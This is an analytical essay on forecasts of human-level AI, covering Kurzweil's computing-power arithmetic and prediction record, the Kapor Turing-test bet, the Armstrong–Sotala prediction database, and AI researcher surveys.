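Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the brain's computing power multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he worked from parts of the brain that researchers thought they understood. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina's image processing. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retinal tissue involved, so Moravec estimated roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Similar scaling from models of hearing and of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil raised the figure to 10¹⁶ to be cautious, and allowed 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to copy a particular person.

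Kurzweil took the agreement between these methods as a sign that their estimates were about right. However, the methods all assume that the rest of the brain works much like the part someone has modeled. If reasoning needs far more computation per neuron than vision or hearing does, all the estimates are too low.

The date follows from arithmetic. Kurzweil wrote that a personal computer in 2005 performed more than 10⁹ calculations per second. If it performed exactly 10⁹ and cost $1,000, reaching his brain estimate of 10¹⁶ for the same price requires a ten-millionfold improvement, or log₂(10⁷) ≈ 23.3 doublings. The table shows the year in which $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain, for three doubling times and for brain estimates 100 times lower and higher than his.

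| Calculations per second in a brain | Doublings needed from 2005 | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 16.6 | 2022 | 2030 | 2038 |
| 10¹⁶ | 23.3 | 2028 | 2040 | 2052 |
| 10¹⁸ | 29.9 | 2035 | 2050 | 2065 |

If computing doubles annually, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than seven years. Kurzweil often makes this point, and claims that even a thousandfold error would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. These delays are short only because he expects such fast doubling. With a two-year doubling time, a thousandfold error would delay the Singularity by 20 years. Even if the brain estimate is correct, lengthening the doubling time from one year to two delays his central date by more than 23 years.

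Kurzweil himself dates this step to 2020, 2023 and 2025 in different passages of the 2005 book. All are earlier than the table's 2028, mainly because he expects the doubling time to keep shrinking. The projections from 2000 onward in his 2001 essay also assume the type of calculation used in neural networks, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. That assumption alone brings the date forward by about six years. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days at MIT and would do so again in 25 years. The first billionfold gain took roughly four decades, or one doubling every 16 months, and the next would need a doubling every ten months.

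### From hardware to human-level software

In 2001 Kurzweil called fast hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in 2005 he allowed about ten years for software to catch up with the hardware he expected by around 2020. The 2029 date depends on that ten-year estimate, which has much less evidence behind it than the hardware trend.

Kurzweil's preferred source of software was the brain. He expected scanners to improve exponentially, researchers to turn the scans into working models of one region after another, and engineers to build machines on the same principles. He had real examples, such as a program by Lloyd Watts that located sounds using a model of human hearing. But he had no curve showing how much of the brain researchers understood each year. In 2001 he thought the most practical way to capture every important detail would be to send nanobots, robots the size of blood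 cells, into the brain, and he expected these to be viable by 2030. That was a year too late for his 2029 prediction, so cruder scanners would have had to be good enough.

The 2001 essay also describes another approach, much more briefly. Engineers could train massive neural networks to understand language, then have them read "all of the world's literature" and gather more knowledge from the web. This is fairly close to how companies now build language models, though Kurzweil thought copying the brain was the more compelling plan.

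Once a computer reached human level, Kurzweil expected it to "necessarily soar past it". A computer can pass on what it has learned in seconds, whereas a person who learns French cannot copy the skill into someone else's head. Computers also run faster and forget less. These are good reasons to expect a human-level machine to be superhuman in some ways, but they don't show when the Singularity would happen.

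### From 2029 to 2045

Good's argument might suggest that Kurzweil estimated how quickly machines could redesign themselves. In fact he multiplied computing per dollar by the money spent on it:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times as much, and gets 10²⁶. This equals ten billion human brains, or roughly all of humanity.
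- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. The same trillion dollars buys 10³⁵, a billion times all of humanity.

Kurzweil placed the Singularity at the point where machine intelligence would be a billion times greater than humanity's, because he thought merely equaling humanity would not be a profound enough change. Choosing a million or a trillion instead would have moved the date by several years.

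The arithmetic also requires progress to accelerate sharply. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, computing per dollar has to double about 30 times in some 13 years, or once every five months. If it doubled once a year, the rate Kurzweil measured in 2001, the same growth would take until the early 2060s. Even the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* is too slow. The appendix puts 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 at around 2049, and the formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ for 2045, roughly a fortieth of what is needed.

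Kurzweil has also given different figures for how much human intelligence will increase by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by then, while in a Guardian interview cited by Mediafax he said a million.

A larger problem is that computing power is not the same as intelligence. With a billion times the computing power, a chess program that tries every sequence of moves could look only about six moves further ahead. Other programs make better use of extra computing power, but Kurzweil's 2045 calculation has no term for how much better. It projects the growth of hardware, and he draws a conclusion about intelligence from that.

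### Moravec and Vinge

Moravec had already reached an earlier date by the same method. In 1988 he expected human-like machines by about 2010. By 1997 he was arguing for a few decades more, reasoning that weak computers had slowed AI's progress. He noted that the computing power available to individual AI programs had doubled every year since 1990 and would reach 500 million instructions per second in 1998. His estimate for the brain was 200,000 times higher, and annual doubling would close that gap by about 2016.

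IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ calculations per second, in about 2005, but no human-like machine followed. Either the brain does more computation than Moravec thought, or researchers had enough computing power but did not know how to use it to build such a machine.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, also relied largely on the hardware trend. In a 1993 lecture at a NASA-sponsored symposium, quoted in Maisonneuve (2010), he said, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to that range in *The Technological Singularity*. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the range does not end until 2030.

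Vinge used "Singularity" to mean the arrival of minds that surpass humans, so his predicted date of 2030 is closer in meaning to Kurzweil's 2029 than to Kurzweil's 2045. Both men were extrapolating the same trend, so the fact that they reached similar dates adds little support to either.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the software step in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level software requires either a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience had barely begun and would have to speed up enormously. They expected it to slow down instead, because each advance in understanding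 a natural system requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories than the last. They called this the complexity brake.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain cannot be as complicated as they feared, because its design has to fit in the genome. He had calculated in 2005 that the genome's roughly 800 million bytes, much of them repetition, compress to between 30 and 100 million. He concluded that the brain must reuse simple designs many times, as the cerebellum repeats a wiring pattern billions of times.

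This reply shows that the instructions for a newborn brain are short, not that anyone can work out what they do. It also leaves out learning. Kurzweil himself estimates that contact with the world makes a brain about a billion times more complex than the genome.

Engineers have since avoided the problem through large-scale training. They specify a network and a learning rule, and training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until it predicts text well. The instructions are short, as Kurzweil said of the genome, and the result is so complicated that nobody fully understands it, as Allen and Greaves would have expected. But engineers can use it without understanding it. Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience, since nobody has reverse-engineered a human brain and the leading AI systems draw little on brain scans. They were too pessimistic about building AI from scratch, which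 they doubted because the AI programs of 2011 were narrow and brittle. Their actual forecast was that the Singularity would not happen by 2045, which is still 19 years away.

### Exponentials and S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects to the trend itself, arguing that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches a limit. The standard equation for such a curve is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the quantity that grows, r its initial growth rate and K the ceiling. While N is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 1 percent below the exponential it began as, and at 10 percent it is 10 percent below. Nobody could see such differences on Kurzweil's chart, which covers 14 powers of ten, so the chart cannot show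 how far away the ceiling is.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess makes the related complaint that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. He describes progress doubling in 14 years, then in another seven, and so on. These halving intervals add up to 28 years, after which progress would be infinite. The complaint fits some of Kurzweil's rhetoric but not his mathematics. In his 2005 appendix, Kurzweil considers equations that reach infinity on a definite date and rejects them because matter and energy appear to be finite.

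Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He argues that a new technology takes over when the old one's curve flattens, as had happened at least four times in computing, and that the final limit on computing power is very high. He cites estimates that a one-kilogram computer could perform 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat, which is 10²⁶ times his figure for a brain.

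Cost or engineering could stop growth far below the physical limit, so that limit provides little support for a forecast for 2045. Four successful replacements also don't guarantee that the next will arrive on time. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Computers in 2026 still run on silicon, and AI companies have gained much of their extra computing power by buying more chips, which also has limits.

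Experience with training language models gives Modis some further support. Their errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers use more computation, but each further reduction of the same proportion requires multiplying the computation again. Exponential growth in computing has therefore produced steady rather than exponential gains on this measure. If that growth slowed, the gains would slow too, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

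### Did hardware bring the software with it?

In 2010, neuroscientists and AI researchers were objecting that nobody had any idea how to build a machine that could pass as human. John Rennie criticized Kurzweil in IEEE Spectrum that year, complaining that he simply expected Moore's law to remove such obstacles.

Faster chips did lead to better software, to a surprising extent, so a skeptic who said in 2010 that they never would was wrong. The basic methods for training neural networks were already decades old by then, and they became far more capable when researchers ran them with much more computation and data.

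Kurzweil nevertheless estimated the wrong quantity. He calculated the speed needed to run a brain, but creating a capable AI depends on the total computation used in training. A brain that performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second performs about 10²⁵ in 30 years. By outside estimates, OpenAI used more than that to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023, at a reported cost of more than $100 million. GPT-4 could write essays and pass professional exams, but it could not do everything a person can. That much computation therefore produced much more than the critics of 2010 expected, but less than Kurzweil's reasoning would suggest, since he equated computing with intelligence. It also cost about 100,000 times his figure of $1,000, so companies reached that total by spending more, well before the price fell as far as he had forecast.

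### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bets that one will. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

The test is much harder than the five-minute one that Turing proposed. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

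- A committee of three chooses three judges and three human contestants whom the judges do not know.
- Each judge interviews the computer and the three humans by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
- The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the humans.

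The ranking condition is so strict that a fourth human in the computer's place could fail it up to half the time, because two of the other three have to rank no higher. The rules also require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass, which could cause trouble in 2029.

Kurzweil has not tried to win the bet on easier terms. In 2014 the promoters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the chatbot, found it lacking and published the transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. GPT-4.5's reported five-minute pass in 2025 does not meet the conditions of the bet either.

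The bet was still open in September 2025, when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). On a separate question, they gave a median date of April 2029 for an AI first passing a long Turing test with informed judges trying to expose it.

Kurzweil could win the bet and still be wrong about AGI. The bet concerns text conversation, while *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A machine could pass for human in a two-hour chat and still be unable to run a laboratory or repair a sink.

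## How accurate have Kurzweil's predictions been?

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes predictions for 2029 and also describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. People use the chapters on those two earlier years to judge how far to trust his predictions for 2029. Kurzweil puts his accuracy for 2009 at 86 percent. Two groups of volunteers put it at 42 and 30 percent, and a third group put his accuracy for 2019 at about 24 percent. Much of the gap comes from how the graders interpreted his wording.

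### Kurzweil's own count

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct". That makes 102 of 108, or 94 percent, as IEEE Spectrum reported. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) had divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 147. He marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86 percent.

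"Essentially correct" means that the event had not happened by the end of 2009 but looked likely within a year or two. Kurzweil defends the category by saying that he made predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. He also objects that critics pick out his failures, citing one who listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones. The complaint is fair, and grading every prediction is the right response, but his own grading is very lenient.

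For instance, he had predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's hardware capacity, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. The IBM machine he cites as already running performed a little over one million billion. He marked the prediction "essentially correct" because IBM was building a machine of the required speed for 2012. When computing grows exponentially, a machine nearly 20 times too slow may be only a few years late, so a prediction can be marked "essentially correct" despite a very large shortfall in speed.

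Some of the predictions he marked fully correct are also doubtful. He counted his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" as correct, citing a forecast that one main type would reach 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015. He did the same with his prediction that phone calls would "routinely" include high-resolution moving images, although he acknowledged that most US wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls.

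The list also contains duplicates. The claim that people create most text by speaking appears twice, once as partially correct and once as wrong. Real-time speech translation appears once as essentially correct and once as correct, with the same iPhone app as evidence both times.

Other futurists who grade their own predictions get similar scores. The blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy* accepts Kurzweil's count as essentially sound, and rates 88 percent of the forecasts by its author's own team as correct or essentially correct.

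### What independent graders found

Stuart Armstrong, the lead author of the study of famous AI predictions discussed earlier, organized two larger checks. For the first, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Not everyone rated every statement, but averaging by volunteer instead of by rating made very little difference. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, was harsher. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50 percent.

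The second check, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), covered 105 statements about 2019 and used the same scale. Of 46 people who signed up, 34 returned ratings, and 24 of those rated every statement. Their 3,078 ratings were 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecidable and 15 percent weakly false. The rest, slightly more than half, were false.

| Graders | Year predicted | Number of statements | True or nearly true |
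|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

The volunteers were not a random sample, and some of them may not have known how widely a technology had spread. The gap between the two groups that graded the predictions for 2009 shows how much the choice of grader matters. But the volunteers agreed reasonably well on the 2019 statements. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged 0.97, where 0 means complete agreement and 2 means an even split between true and false. They were unanimous on five statements, all of which they rated false.

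A later review gave an even lower score of 7 percent. It graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that one of his supporters had cited alongside the 86 percent figure. The reviewer, who also graded several other futurists, left out statements too vague to score, including any claim that something "may" happen. This probably lowers the score, because it removes predictions that cannot fail. The Wikipedia list is also a different selection from the 147 predictions that Kurzweil graded, so the two percentages are not fully comparable.

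None of these percentages measures skill directly. Armstrong told the 2019 volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would have counted as a success. A forecaster with a low score can also have some skill. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, because even 30 percent is far better than random guessing among everything that might happen. Random guessing is a very low bar, and a better comparison would be with other informed people writing in 1999, but nobody asked such a group to predict the same things.

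### One set of predictions, two scores

Three of the 2009 predictions show how the scoring rule changes the result. The generous score below gives credit for each claim in a prediction separately, under any reasonable reading of the words. The strict score gives credit only if the whole prediction is true in the ordinary sense of the words.

| Prediction for 2009 | Generous | Strict |
|---|---|---|
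| Telephone communication is "primarily wireless" | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Personal computers come in many sizes and shapes, and are "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| People dictate most text to software, keyboards are still in use, and the software is far more accurate than human transcribers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The prediction about telephones was right however it is interpreted. By 2009 an estimated 67 percent of the world's people used mobile phones and about 18 percent used fixed lines.

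The clothing prediction is arguable. Kurzweil counts phones in pockets and music players worn on sleeves, and his examples of computers embedded in clothing include a line of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. Most people would say a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket. The dictation prediction was false, but it gets a point under the generous rule because keyboards had not disappeared.

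Armstrong's list also splits predictions this way. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The list counts this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The second claim adds almost nothing to the first, so half credit seems too much for a prediction whose only bold part failed.

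Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong picked ten of Kurzweil's predictions at random and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one unclassifiable. A reader who graded the same ten gave Kurzweil a score of 10 to 20 percent. The reader thought the scores differed mainly because Armstrong accepted a prediction as weakly true if most of it held up, while the reader wanted every part to be basically right.

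Splitting predictions into separate claims does not always help the forecaster. Kurzweil's own score fell from 94 to 86 percent when he went from 108 predictions to 147. If several claims rest on one failed assumption, splitting them counts the same mistake many times. Failed predictions about virtual reality, for example, lowered Kurzweil's 2019 score considerably. Likewise, one correct guess about faster chips can count as several successes. The 105 statements therefore amount to far fewer than 105 independent tests.

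Vague predictions cause a different problem, because they can be false on one reading and trivial on another. At a conference in February 2005, Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." That was false if taken literally, but if it meant that phones and other small devices would do a computer's work, it was already happening when he said it, as John Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum. The BlackBerry smartphone had been on sale since 2002.

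Rennie made a similar point about Kurzweil's 1990 prediction of portable computers connected to international networks, which admirers often cite. In 1987, people in France were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil was right, and many people doubted at the time that such services would catch on in the United States, but his prediction was less original than its reputation suggests.

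### Did the predictions about AI do better?

A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests that Kurzweil expected too much change in hardware and biology, but that his software predictions were generally much better. If so, his record on AI would deserve more weight than his overall score.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009. The chapters on computers, education, disabilities and communication contain 77 predictions, and he marked only ten partially correct or wrong. Six of those ten concern software for speech and language. People were not dictating most of their text, students were not talking to their computers, synthetic voices did not sound fully human, and deaf people did not commonly use portable devices that transcribed speech. Several of his successful predictions about speech concerned reading machines for blind or dyslexic people, which his own companies made.

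Much of the speech and language software arrived later. According to the comment, written about a decade after 2009, good speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become usable only in the previous few years. As of 2026, ordinary phones can do all of this, and AI assistants hold long conversations in convincing voices. Kurzweil also expected neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection, to take up most computing by 2019. He was right that neural networks would become important, which many researchers would have dismissed at the time, but wrong about genetic algorithms. His best-timed AI prediction, in his 1990 book, was that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997.

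His other predictions have aged worse:

- **Virtual reality.** In 2005 he expected full-immersion virtual reality, written directly onto the retina, by 2010. Headsets exist in 2026, but few people use them for everyday work or conversation.
- **Nanotechnology.** The carbon nanotube circuits that he expected to be common by 2019 have still not replaced silicon.
- **Lifespan.** In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual rate was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it did not take off. By 2016 he was giving a date of 2029, so the forecast had moved back 18 years in 15.

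He was also noncommittal about medicine. In a dialogue in the 1999 book, a fictional interviewer from the future tells him that new drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he had not been willing to predict this.

The comment therefore holds up better in 2026 than it would have in 2009. The AI predictions were mostly premature, and many of the other predictions have still not come true. The comparison is rough because it relies on a small number of examples and none of the volunteer assessments scored the subjects separately. It is also better evidence about speech and translation than about general intelligence, which is much harder to achieve.

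### Should a late success count?

Some people have suggested that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were mostly correct by 2019. His predictions for 2019 should then be mostly correct by 2029 if he is consistently a decade early, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. Armstrong proposed grading the 2019 predictions again in both years.

A higher score at that point would be weak evidence of foresight, because most of the predictions, barring a disaster, will stay true once they come true. Anyone who lists possible technologies and waits long enough will have a good record, but Kurzweil claimed to know roughly when they would arrive.

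A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to be remote by 2019. Both predictions failed, then seemed to succeed in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The technology had been available for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person. Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore the pandemic, which was right for a test of predictions about 2019.

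Predictions that come true late help measure how early a forecaster's dates tend to be. In 1999 Kurzweil expected translating telephones to be in common use within ten years, but they took about twenty. This prediction should count as right about the technology and wrong about the date, because a single rating such as "essentially correct" hides the length of the delay.

### What the record implies for 2029

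Kurzweil made his prediction of human-level AI by 2029 thirty years in advance. About 42 percent of his ten-year predictions were true or weakly true by the more favorable volunteer count, compared with about 24 percent of his twenty-year predictions. The graders and statements differed, so these figures don't establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect a thirty-year prediction to be more reliable. The 24 percent figure is also not an estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2029, because the 2019 list mixes easy statements with very ambitious ones, and human-level AI is more ambitious than nearly all of them.

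Kurzweil's dates were usually too early, which suggests a later date here too. A ten-year delay would move 2029 to 2039. If progress takes twice as long as he expected, the 30 years from 1999 to 2029 become 60, which moves the date to 2059. A handful of AI predictions that ran late is too little evidence to show which correction is better, or whether either applies, and his chess prediction needed no correction.

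In a film Kurzweil made, an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033, so he loses his bet with Mitchell Kapor. He argues that his vision of the future would still have been essentially correct. A four-year error would be impressive for a forecast made in 1999. His record doesn't rule out 2029, but it is too poor to justify accepting the date on his authority. With less than four years to go, the abilities of current AI systems and their rate of improvement are much better evidence than his old predictions about other technology.

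## Can experts say when human-level AI will arrive?

Kurzweil is only one forecaster, and most of the founders' famous predictions came from a handful of men. Researchers have since collected published predictions and surveyed thousands of AI scientists, and they have found little sign that anyone can predict when human-level AI will arrive. But the best-known study reaching this conclusion contains a spreadsheet error, and surveyed researchers now give much earlier dates than they did in 2016.

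### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI dating back to the 1950s. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the database for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature systematically. Ninety-five of the predictions gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

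Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. If a predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year. If someone gave a date only for weaker or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. He sometimes had to guess, since a phrase like "within thirty years" can mean either a range or a deadline.

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 attributed to non-experts (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the forecasts, and that recent predictions probably had the same biases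 as the failed ones.

A cynical explanation for the twenty-year answer is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work sound relevant but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass them. Another theory, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people expect AI near the end of their own lives, early enough to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which counts against the theory. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same material, found almost no correlation between a person's age and the predicted number of years to AI (r = −0.017). If the theory were right, older people should have predicted much shorter waits.

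The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. The 15 failures therefore could not include a recent prediction that AI was fifty years away. A twenty-year forecast is also not wrong just because many people make it. The median date in the original database was 2030, which is still in the future.

### The misread column

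The database did not record which predictors were experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the mistake to a column for how each predictor reached a date. One possible entry was "expert authority", which apparently covered both experts who gave an intuition without an argument and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this probably caused the mistake.

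The mix-up put some people in both groups. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each counted as an expert for one prediction and a non-expert for another. Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article contained the disputed Minsky quotation, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by the type of person who made them. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people who worked specifically on general intelligence, a small community at the time.

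| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers have tended to predict earlier dates than other AI researchers, although the data are sparse. AI Impacts cleaned the database by removing duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers.

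The correction removes the evidence that experts predict just like amateurs, but it doesn't show that experts predict well. Two groups of specialists whose predictions differ by 18 years cannot both be good guides to the date. The AGI researchers may have known more about the problem, or people who expected AGI soon may have been more likely to work on it, and we can't tell which from the database.

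The database does offer some support for treating the founders as a special case. All six predictions from before 1980 expected a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had been equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would have fallen below it only 1.6 percent of the time. Otherwise, predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, however, so the database provides little evidence about whether earlier generations put AI the same distance away.

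Public predictions also come from people who chose to make them. When AI Impacts compared these predictions with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Researchers with exciting views probably publish them more often, which is a good reason to prefer surveys.

### Why expertise might not help

Armstrong and Sotala's second argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. They drew on psychological research, including work by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, on which tasks experts do well. Experts tend to be good at problems that repeat and that they can break into parts and analyze objectively. Above all, they need feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and can adjust, but someone who predicts AGI in 2045 will learn almost nothing about that prediction for decades and will never get to try again under similar conditions.

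How well people can predict AI's arrival also depends on the kind of work that remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which takes a lot of labor and money, from insight, which takes new ideas. People can estimate grind fairly well. Video games, for example, usually come out late but not absurdly late, even though making them takes creativity. But mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, because nobody knows when the necessary idea will come. People who forecast that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed treat the whole problem as grind, usually without showing that no new idea is needed.

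Many researchers in 2026 give an early date for AGI even though they think it requires a fundamental discovery. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 52.4 percent thought AGI would take such a discovery, and 66 percent thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18 percent of the sample must therefore have held both views. Some of them may believe that the discovery has already happened, but the rest are predicting when someone will make it.

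Forecasting can still be improved. Armstrong and Sotala recommend building explicit models, splitting the problem into smaller ones, and making interim predictions that can be proven wrong early. Forecasts of specific achievements provide some of the feedback that predictions of AGI lack.

### Can anyone forecast ten years ahead?

It is unclear whether AI is unusually hard to forecast, because there is little good evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts have been in any field. Open Philanthropy looked for such evidence because it relies on forecasts of ten years or more to make grants. Its report *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviews existing studies and one that Open Philanthropy commissioned, and concludes that very little can be learned from any of them.

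Often nobody can say whether the old forecasts came true. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would progress to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a program that scored well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how confident the mistaken ones were. Most studies also did not compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the existing trend, so a high score may just mean that the questions were easy.

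Even a precise forecast can be misjudged if it is graded carelessly. A 1975 forecast described the deep-space communication stations that would exist in 1985. The commissioned study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, so it marked this one wrong by 13 years because the stations had already existed in 1972.

The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts and non-experts for probabilities on carefully worded political and economic questions. His published scores can be converted into more familiar quantities:

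| Forecasters and range | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | About 15 points | About 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | About 16 points | About 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | About 15 points | About 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | About 14 points | About 13% |

The table shows a much smaller decline in accuracy than the claim, sometimes attributed to Tetlock, that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. It also shows that expertise brought almost no advantage on the longer questions. But only a few ten-year forecasts, and no 25-year ones, had come due when Tetlock published these scores in 2005, so the scores provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of any twenty-year forecast, let alone one about a machine that has never existed.

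A skeptic can fairly say that nobody has demonstrated the skill needed to predict that AGI will arrive in 2045, but predicting that it won't arrive by then requires the same skill. The evidence supports wide uncertainty, including some probability on dates that seem too early.

### The surveys since 2016

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) between 2040 and 2050 across all respondents. AI Impacts has since run the largest series of such surveys, asking mostly the same questions in four rounds to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The table gives the dates by which the combined answers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving.

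| Survey taken | Respondents | HLMI | Years ahead | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Later publications, including *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 round.

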